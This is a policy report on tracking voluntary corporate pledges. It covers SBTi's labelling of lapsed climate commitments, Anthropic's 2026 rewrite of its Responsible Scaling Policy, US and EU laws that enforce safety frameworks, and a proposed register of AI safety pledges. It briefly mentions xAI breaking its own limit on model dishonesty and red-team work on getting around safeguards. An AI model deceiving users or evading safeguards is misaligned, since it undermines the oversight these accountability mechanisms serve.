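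But 9% isn't obviously a rush, because a steady flow would have put between 5% and 11% of submissions in any three months. Companies had between 27 and 55 months until that deadline, depending on when they joined. Even if submissions sped up, companies might have responded to the reminder rather than to the threat of a label. Some told SBTi that they had lost track of their commitment when staff left, or hadn't known about it until the final reminder.

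The overall numbers don't suggest a large effect either. According to the same report, the number of companies with approved targets grew by 98% in 2021, 92% in 2022 and 102% in 2023, the label's first year. A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in these figures, since many companies submit targets without committing first.

Some companies disliked the label enough to ask SBTi for an exemption, saying they had missed the deadline for reasons beyond their control, such as staff turnover. This suggests that they cared about their reputations, though asking for an exemption is easier than setting a target.

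### The 239 companies and their reasons

SBTi analysed 971 of the campaign's companies, excluding those that had merged, had withdrawn quietly or were waiting for industry rules. Of the 590 that had promised a net-zero target, 351 had set one or were having one checked by March 2024. The other 239 got the label, and about 60% of them already had an approved near-term target.

SBTi reported that 84% of the 971 companies set a target or were having one checked, but that figure includes companies that promised a net-zero target and delivered only a near-term one. SBTi removed at least one commitment from 284 of the 971, or 29%.

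When SBTi asked late companies what had happened, 62 replied, and 92% of those still intended to submit targets. The companies that replied were probably more committed than those that didn't. SBTi published the answers on the day it labelled the 239 companies, so they don't show how many followed through. Kaspereit's data cover the next six months and include companies that vanished and later came back, so somebody could compare how often companies set targets after being labelled and after being silently deleted.

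Some of the late companies told SBTi that they had signed up before it published its net-zero standard, so they did not know what the standard would require. Others said they doubted they could reach the target or were struggling with scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and from customers' use of its products. In a separate survey of the whole campaign, 54% of companies named scope 3 as a barrier to setting a net-zero target.

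Companies in farming and food also blamed SBTi's changing rules. Smithfield Foods, an American pork producer that SBTi labelled in August 2023, told Rives that new requirements for land-based emissions had made the deadline impossible to meet. SBTi issued those requirements in September 2022, when many companies had been in the campaign for more than two years, as edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?* points out. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't excuse every company, because the requirements also affected food retailers, and 13 of the 14 in the campaign set targets.

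Amazon, which SBTi labelled in the same month, also blamed the new rules. It promised to keep working with SBTi but said it would look for other organisations to validate its targets.

The label made lapsed promises easier to report. Journalists had covered none of the 2020 targets that quietly disappeared, but edie's *hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to scope 3 challenges* named Microsoft, Unilever, Diageo, Marks & Spencer and Procter & Gamble as soon as SBTi labelled them. Less well-known companies could still escape attention. RNZ's *Companies quietly quitting climate schemes* (2025) describes several New Zealand companies that left without announcing it, so their customers would have had to check the dashboard to find out.

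### Where the figure of 531 comes from

Articles about SBTi sometimes cite 531 terminated commitments. Toktay, Shubham and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology made this count and published it in *The Conversation*. It covers commitments that ended after SBTi introduced the new policy in January 2023. Of these, 497 expired, companies withdrew 16, and the article doesn't explain the other 18. The researchers also counted 695 companies that had withdrawn a commitment or let one expire over the previous decade.

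People can easily confuse these totals with SBTi's:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | Campaign companies that SBTi labelled in March 2024 over a net-zero promise | SBTi |
| 245 | Long-term commitments labelled by March 2024, including some from outside the campaign | Kaspereit |
| 284 | Campaign companies that had lost any commitment by March 2024 | SBTi |
| 531 | All commitments that ended after January 2023 | Toktay and colleagues |
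| 695 | All companies that withdrew a commitment or let one expire over about ten years | Toktay and colleagues |

Toktay and colleagues found an earlier wave of exits unrelated to labels. In April 2019 SBTi decided to require more ambitious targets, and 94 of the 500 companies that had committed or set a target by the end of 2018 then ended their initial commitments. Stricter rules alone can evidently drive companies out, so some of the exits after 2023 might have happened without the label.

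### A target promised, a target approved, emissions cut

The dashboard covers the first two of these. "Committed" means a company has promised to set a target, and "targets set" means SBTi Services has approved one. Neither status shows whether the company's emissions have fallen.

SBTi justified the 2022 policy partly by asserting that companies with science-based targets cut emissions more and faster than other companies, but the research is less clear. Toktay and colleagues found that companies with approved targets were cutting emissions by a median of 5.4% a year. But they had no comparison group, and their figures cover only companies for which SBTi had emissions data. Companies that were already cutting emissions may also be more likely to ask for approval.

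Kaspereit reviewed 20 studies that use SBTi data, several of which compare participants with other companies. Their results range from nothing to substantial cuts:

- Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies reduced their emissions after committing, but only slightly, and that those that committed tended to have lower emissions already.
- Gehrke and colleagues found that companies with a science-based target had emissions 4% to 15% lower.
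- Berg, Huidobro and Rigobon found no evidence that setting a target led to cuts once they accounted for whether an outside firm had checked the company's emissions data. Companies that paid for such checks did reduce their emissions relative to their size.

Many of the 20 studies took their list of companies from a single download. Before 2023 the list left out companies that SBTi had deleted, and Kaspereit calculates that it could be missing up to a quarter of the participants. If the missing companies were doing worse than the rest, these studies overstate how effective SBTi was.

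*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) summarises several more recent studies with stronger methods, which follow companies before and after they join SBTi and compare them with similar companies. These studies find that companies that join already differ from the rest before joining, and that joining has a limited average effect in the first few years.

Dietz and Hastreiter used the same approach for net-zero targets in general, whether or not SBTi had approved them. Among about 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries, 70 had such a target in 2019 and 1,236 had one in 2024. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts after a company adopted one. Most estimates pointed towards lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. A few years may be too short to test targets that run to 2050.

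Companies can report lower emissions without actually cutting them by buying renewable energy certificates. A certificate proves that somebody generated a certain amount of renewable electricity, and whoever buys it can count that electricity as their own. Suppose a factory uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year from a coal-powered grid and buys certificates for 60 gigawatt-hours from an old wind farm. It can report that its emissions from electricity fell by 60%, but if the wind farm would have run anyway, the coal plants burn as much coal as before. The purchase reduces emissions only if it leads somebody to generate more renewable power.

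*The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an analysis by Hans and Mooldijk (2026) for NewClimate Institute, reports that SBTi's own evidence review in March 2025 found "limited consensus" on whether such certificates can support a claim of lower emissions. The objection applies most directly to emissions from purchased electricity, which companies have also found easiest to cut.

### What the 2026 standard does about missed targets

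SBTi published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026. It takes effect on 1 February 2027, though companies can still set targets under the old version until the end of 2027. SBTi used to concentrate on approving targets, with a review every five years. Under the new rules it will also assess whether companies met their targets.

A near-term target now lasts five years, and companies must report their progress every year. Within 12 months of the target's end, the company must submit an assessment of its progress, the obstacles it met and how it responded to them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*. Larger companies need an independent firm to check the figures. This check matters because neither SBTi nor its approved validators independently verify companies' emissions data, as SBTi (2026) acknowledges.

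Missing a target doesn't automatically end a company's participation. Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), companies pursue targets on a "best-efforts basis", and a company with higher emissions at the end of one period has to make steeper cuts in the next. In a simplified example, a company that emits 100 units in 2030 and must get down to 10 by 2050 in a straight line has to cut 4.5 units a year, which would bring it to 77.5 in 2035. If it gets only to 90, it has 15 years to cut the remaining 80 units, so its next target requires cuts of about 5.3 units a year, but it doesn't have to make up for the extra emissions released in the meantime.

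This penalty also works only on companies that stay in the scheme. SBTi expects companies to set a new target for each period, but Hans and Mooldijk point out that the standard doesn't require them to set another after the first. In a separate manual, SBTi will set the minimum progress a company must make before it can renew. Until those criteria apply, it is hard to tell whether a company could miss one target after another and stay on the list.

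Net-zero targets, which the 239 companies had failed to set, are optional under version 2.0. Hans and Mooldijk see this as a retreat, because the previous net-zero standard required them. SBTi replies that little has changed, since companies could already get a near-term target approved under separate rules that version 2.0 absorbs. Both descriptions are accurate. All companies now need a plan for reaching their targets, and larger ones must publish it.

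Hans and Mooldijk's main criticism is that companies have too many ways to set a target. Two competitors could both get SBTi's approval for targets that outsiders can't compare, even if one is far more demanding. This already happened under the old rules, when SBTi approved targets for the fast-fashion company Shein and so put it in the same category as H&M, although Hans and Mooldijk think the two companies' plans differ greatly in quality. They accept that looser rules may attract more companies, but think people will then learn less about each company from its approval.

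### Lessons for a register of AI pledges

The clearest lesson is to keep lapsed promises visible, because deleting them made SBTi's record look better than it was and misled researchers for years. An AI register should go further than SBTi and keep the lapse on record even after a company fulfills its promise late, with the dates of both. It should also distinguish companies that have missed a deadline from those waiting for someone else's decision, as SBTi does by keeping a commitment active while it checks a target submitted on time.

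SBTi could mark commitments as lapsed only because each one had a deadline. Most of the 2023 White House commitments on AI have none, so a company can neglect them without ever being late. A register's maintainers can't impose deadlines on companies, but they can set a review date for each pledge and mark it "unconfirmed" if the company has published no new evidence by then.

Anyone relying on a validator's verdict has reason to check who pays for it. SBTi Services' *SBTi Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024) explains that the validator is a trading company whose profits, if any, go to the charity that writes the standards. SBTi therefore has a financial reason to set standards that many companies can meet, although it has put standard-setting and validation in separate organisations to reduce this conflict. Its main funders include the Bezos Earth Fund, created by Amazon's founder, but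 SBTi labelled Amazon the same way as other late companies.

Amazon's response suggests another risk, which is that a company unhappy with one validator can look for another. AI companies can do the same under the White House accord, because each hires its own auditor and the accord doesn't define independence.

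## Does public tracking make companies keep promises, or promise less?

Public tracking gives a company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them. Which effect is stronger seems to depend mostly on how hard the promises are to keep. A company that expects outsiders to check may as well keep an easy promise, but if the promise is hard, it can promise something vaguer or withdraw the promise before it falls due. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is the best-documented AI case, although outside scrutiny was probably only part of the cause.

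Laws in California, New York and the EU now make some voluntary pledges legally binding. They penalise companies for breaking their own safety frameworks but mostly let companies decide what to put in them.

### Why tracking might work, and why it might backfire

A company faces few consequences for breaking a promise if nobody notices. A public record makes breaches easier to find, so customers, investors, regulators and staff can react. Recruits may matter most in AI, because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible.

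Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes the policy made Anthropic's models better at resisting attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly set this goal. Anthropic also published a report on its safeguards, and when somebody proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

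Tracking could backfire because a tracker can catch a company breaking a promise only if the promise was definite. If definite promises lead to bad publicity and vague ones don't, companies will learn to make vague promises.

Both arguments can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company gains 10 units of goodwill from a specific safety promise, and 6 from a vague one that nobody could ever show it had broken. If outsiders catch it breaking the specific promise, it loses 20. The company chooses whatever leaves it best off:

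| | 10% chance of getting caught | 90% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the specific promise costs 3 | Makes it and breaks it (ends with 8) | Makes it and keeps it (ends with 7) |
| Keeping the specific promise costs 15 | Makes it and breaks it (ends with 8) | Makes the vague promise (ends with 6) |

With weak tracking, the average penalty for breaking a promise is 2, so the company breaks it whether it is easy or hard to keep. Strong tracking raises the average penalty to 18, which is enough to make the company keep the easy promise. But keeping the hard promise would leave it worse off than promising nothing, so it makes the vague promise instead. If companies got no credit for vague promises, it would still avoid the hard promise and would promise nothing.

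Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made a similar argument in an online discussion following the May 2025 article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. A reader had suggested a watchdog with a "wall of shame" for companies that broke their commitments. Stein-Perlman replied that this would discourage companies from making commitments precise enough to be broken. In his view, a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them is usually better than one that makes none, but only the first would appear on the wall.

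The reader then proposed a table of desirable practices, coloured by whether each company had never promised the practice, had promised it, or followed it. A company that broke a promise would still rank above one that had made none. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but he worried more that most commitments are so weak or vague that a company could keep them all and still be unsafe. He therefore thinks people overrate compliance tracking, and that it matters more whether a company is on course to be safe.

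### Evidence from other industries

Some companies keep quiet about their climate goals, a practice researchers call greenhushing. South Pole, a consultancy that sells carbon credits, surveyed about 1,200 companies for *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022). Nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based targets. These companies still had targets, so the survey doesn't show that they promised less.

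Companies also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to watchdogs. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017), in *Greenhushing*, compared the websites of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with audits of what the businesses did. The websites mentioned only 30% of the businesses' environmental practices, and the researchers attribute this to the owners' beliefs about what customers wanted to hear.

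Theory suggests that scrutiny can make companies keep their promises or make fewer of them. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company that can publicise its good results and hide its bad ones, and a campaign group that punishes it for doing so. The company can respond by disclosing everything or nothing. A company that isn't sure how good its full record is may find silence safer, so under some conditions the punishment leaves the public with less information.

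Scrutiny has sometimes made companies more open. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 companies based in 45 countries. The companies that did the most environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny. But the study measured how fully companies reported existing damage, and a company can't avoid scrutiny of that damage by declining to make a promise.

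The chemical industry provides a test of promises without penalties. American chemical makers adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required its members to follow codes on preventing pollution and accidents, but in the early years it did not require outside audits or punish members that fell short.

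In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Using a public US government database of toxic emissions, they estimated each factory's expected emissions from its size and industry, then compared this with its actual emissions. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Membership apparently let poor performers benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to earn it.

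This doesn't show that public tracking fails, because outsiders could see each factory's emissions but not how well its owner followed the codes. The programme seems to have worked better for accidents than for pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants produced about 16% more toxic air pollution than comparable plants, after weighting chemicals by harmfulness. Their companion study found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. One possible reason is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant, so members had more to gain from keeping that part of the promise.

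Climate targets and cage-free egg pledges fit the same pattern. Companies that missed climate targets faced no measurable penalty, while food companies kept most of their early cage-free pledges, which were simpler to carry out.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company, provides a small example of a company loosening a precise promise after breaking it. According to Anthropic (2026), a review in October 2024 found several minor breaches of the original policy, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months in the next version, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing.

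Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed far more:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic would pause training or deployment, subject to an escape clause | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
| Protection of model weights against theft by governments | Required once models became capable enough | A recommendation for the whole industry |
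| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Partial, in system cards and occasional reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this made all of the old commitments conditional in principle. They describe the change in version 3.0 as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less, but now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors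 do more or if it has a clear lead. The company did not reduce any safeguards already in place.

The two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders could rarely establish that either condition had been met, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

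The new Roadmap is easier to track. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October. A dated goal gives outsiders something to check well before a crisis, but Anthropic measured its own progress. It also describes the Roadmap's goals as public aims, not "hard commitments".

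Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions by July, each with a marked-up comparison against the one before. It provides no comparison for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, so readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves to see exactly what was removed.

### Why Anthropic dropped it, and how critics replied

Anthropic's official explanation was that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan defended the change with the same argument.

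Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. Its higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against the best-resourced governments. He saw no way to do that within a couple of years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. The threat of a pause also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that they lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result.

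Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone into acting. Anthropic had introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this state of uncertainty, during which most people would see a pause as a false alarm.

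The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the result a race to the bottom, in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which leads companies to weaken them further. Other critics objected less to the decision than to how Anthropic had described the old promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

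Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also argued that if the problem was competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026, including outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

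### Scrutiny, competition or a change of mind?

Competition made the promise harder to keep, but it doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. The main difference by 2026 was that Anthropic might soon have to act on the promise. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and the necessary safeguards were far from ready.

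Anthropic's staff also seem to have changed their minds about what such policies can achieve. Karnofsky's reasons are detailed, and some of them reflect badly on Anthropic, which makes them more believable. But the timing is convenient for Anthropic, which decided that its most demanding promise was a mistake shortly before the promise might take effect.

Nothing suggests that a tracker or a watchdog forced the change. But Karnofsky provides direct evidence for the backfire argument. He had expected companies to revise these policies as they learned, but found that people treated any loosening as dishonourable. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known this. If others who write safety frameworks draw the same lesson, future promises will be more modest from the start.

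Scrutiny probably also influenced how Anthropic made the change. Anthropic announced the new policy, published its reasons and took the criticism before it had to act on the promise. A company that nobody was watching could have left the promise on its website and then ignored it.

Events in November 2026 partly support Karnofsky. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, since it didn't think its newest released model had reached that level. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the equivalent threshold could have forced a pause, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to delay announcing this. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and American law makes companies liable for misleading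 investors, which gave it another reason to be frank.

Later that month, Anthropic nonetheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently act cautiously without a promise that forces it to. But outsiders had no promise to check the delay against, and they learned of it only because Amodei described it.

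### How laws turn a pledge into a duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

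| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | On the company's website, with redactions allowed | As in California | In full to the EU's AI Office; a summary to the public, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Following it | Required | Required | Signatories commit to implementing it |
| Announcing changes | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | As in California | Send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
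| Keeping records | Keep redacted information for five years | As in California | Keep safety documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If a company's framework in California includes the sentence "we will run test T before every release" and the company releases a model without running the test, the state's attorney general can ask a court to fine it. Nobody else can enforce this part of the law, so when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it over GPT-6 Astra, the group could only publish its case and hope the attorney general would act.

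The same company can avoid the fine by deleting the sentence before the release. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public version could be out of date for a month. Anthropic has set itself a stricter deadline, promising in its own policy to publish any new version by the day it takes effect. California and New York both let a company weaken its framework, as long as it explains why.

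The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual sales up to €600 million, while California could fine it no more than $1 million for a single violation. For a company of that size, the bad publicity from a finding in California may matter more than the fine. The EU's larger fines may make it easier for regulators to punish a breach, but outsiders there may see only a summary of the company's framework, so a tracker may find it easier to spot a breach in California.

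### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can also get into legal trouble over a safety claim that no AI law required it to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

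If a company advertised that outside experts tested every model before release, then released some without those tests, the FTC could argue that it had misled its customers. A claim that its models are "safe and responsible" would be much harder to challenge, because courts tend to treat such language as ordinary boasting. Consumer law therefore gives companies the same incentive to be vague that trackers do. A company is also fairly safe if it publicly withdraws a promise before acting against it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim about privacy than for one about how a company guards its model weights.

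The FTC has policed voluntary promises for decades, mainly those in privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises in 2011 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The inquiry began in the summer and covers possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. The agency also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests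 AI models, so outside evaluators' files may become evidence. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is gathering evidence and may still conclude that nobody broke the law.

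States have their own consumer laws. The unfair-competition law that California cites in its Hugging Face suit against OpenAI covers misleading business statements and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Penalties can add up because a court can count many violations if a claim reached many customers. A saved copy of an OpenAI assurance about testing could be useful evidence in such a case. The court has not decided whether OpenAI is liable.

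### A thin document for the regulator

A company can have safety policies beyond the framework that SB 53 makes it follow. Anthropic, for instance, has its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The Midas Project argues that the compliance framework is much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed that framework would probably find that the company had, but would learn little about whether its models were safe.

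Anthropic says it separated the voluntary policy from the compliance framework so that the voluntary policy could concentrate on the worst risks and not grow to cover every legal obligation. This is reasonable, and the compliance framework does cover some risks that the voluntary policy has dropped. But Anthropic also had an obvious legal reason to keep its most demanding promises out of the compliance framework, which California can enforce.

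The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, even though it is a separate document. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California could therefore act if Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have a safeguard that didn't exist, even though the law doesn't require Risk Reports. But the state would have no case if Anthropic merely missed a Roadmap goal and admitted it.

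Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the law's flexibility. According to the Midas Project's summary, he argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its experts wrote detailed requirements in 2023 and concluded within three years that some were unachievable and others reflected the wrong priorities. A legislature would probably have done no better and would have taken longer to correct its mistakes.

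However, rules can be flexible without companies writing them alone. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed that governments set the results they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods, which could then change quickly. No such system exists for AI, and a private body that competes for companies' business might be tempted to be lenient with them.

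## What would keep AI safety pledges checkable for years?

AI safety pledges would stay checkable if somebody kept a public register with a permanent entry for each pledge, listing the evidence about it and every later change to it. Outsiders could start one now from public documents. But the register could record little about conduct inside companies unless evaluators or employees supplied evidence, and the companies largely decide what evaluators may see and publish.

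### One pledge, written out in full

The register needs a separate entry for each company, even when many signed the same text, because one may keep the promise while another breaks it. The entry below covers xAI's promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. The wording comes from the commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
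| Exact text | Signatories will publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France" |
| Source capture | AGORA's plain-text copy, collected on 22 September 2024. Still needed: a capture of the official page from May 2024, with its hash |
| Signatory | xAI, which renamed itself "SpaceXSI" in its terms of service in October 2026 |
| Trigger | None; the promise applied from 21 May 2024 |
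| Deadline | 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit |
| Evidence that would settle it | A framework on xAI's website by that day, with risk thresholds, the reasons for them, safeguards, and a procedure for models that exceed them |
| Status | Lapsed on 11 February 2025; kept late on 20 August 2025 |
| History of changes | February 2025: draft. 20 August 2025: full framework. December 2025 and June 2026: new versions |
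| Company's reply | The draft promised an update within three months. The register still has to ask xAI about the missed deadline |

xAI might dispute two judgements in this entry. "By" the summit could mean before it opened on 10 February, so the entry uses the later date to give the company the benefit of the doubt. xAI could also argue that its February draft counted. But the Midas Project describes the draft as largely placeholders, so it probably lacked much of what the Seoul text requires.

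"Kept late" means only that xAI eventually published a framework. Other entries would track whether the company then followed it. For example, xAI's limit on dishonesty would have its own entry, triggered by the release of a model.

### Five statuses and the rule for changing them

Each entry starts as "open". It stays open until the promise falls due or, for a conditional promise, until the condition arises. After that, the register can give it one of five statuses:

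| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The evidence named in the entry shows that the company did what it promised. For a repeated or conditional promise, this covers one dated occasion only |
| Broken | Evidence shows that the company did something that its wording on that day ruled out |
| Changed | The company replaced or withdrew the wording. The new wording gets a new entry |
| Lapsed | The deadline has passed, the promised thing has not appeared, and the company has offered no evidence of it |
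| Not checkable | Any evidence is inside the company, and nobody independent has seen it |

"Lapsed" is a milder accusation than "broken" because it is based on a failed search, which may have missed something. A promise without a deadline stays open, with the note "unconfirmed" if its review date passes without new evidence.

Anyone could propose a change of status by supplying a dated capture. A second person would read the evidence without seeing the first person's conclusion. If the two agreed, the company would have 14 days to reply, and the register would then publish the new status with the reasoning and any reply. If they disagreed, the old status would stay and the register would publish both readings.

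The register should add each new status below the old one, never replace it. Otherwise it would list xAI's limit on dishonesty only as "changed", which is true but omits the most important fact, that the company broke the limit before removing it.

An entry should stay marked "not checkable" until evidence comes from someone other than the company, such as an evaluator, a court, or an employee whose documents a second source confirms.

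### What AGORA and the OECD already hold

AGORA, which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory runs, already does part of this work. Its record of the Seoul commitments has a summary, subject tags, the full text, the date of collection and a link to the official source. It has no separate entries for the 16 signatories, no verdicts and no replies from companies.

AGORA's categories also suit laws better than pledges. AGORA describes the Seoul commitments as "proposed by a private-sector company, but is not yet enacted", although the companies had already agreed to them and no legislature would enact them. A register could use AGORA's texts but would need its own status labels for pledges.

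In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the "Hiroshima process" code of conduct, which the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks and secure their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its analysis of the first round, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations.

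The OECD questionnaire asks every company the same questions, which makes the companies easier to compare. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD doesn't judge whether they have kept the G7 code. The questionnaire is also based on that code, so a company can complete it without accounting for what it promised in Seoul or at the White House.

### What companies should report

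A better company report would address each pledge separately. Wang and colleagues proposed something similar for the first six months after signing, but a pledge meant to last for years needs a report every year. For each pledge, the report would give the current wording, what the company did that year, what evidence exists, who outside the company has seen it, and what the company is withholding and why.

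The answers have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. An evaluator can't test "We take the security of our weights seriously", but can test "On 1 June, 40 employees could copy the weights of our best model, and our auditor has seen the list". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims that anybody could verify. She is writing mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, where measurement methods are immature. Promises about who can access a file or when a company ran a test are much easier to state as verifiable claims.

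The Seoul signatories have already promised some of this. They agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing the companies' "adherence to that framework", and to give trusted bodies, such as their own governments, more detail than they could publish. The people running a register could ask all 16 companies now to explain how outsiders are involved.

### Evaluators inside the companies

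Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model alone also can't reveal risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

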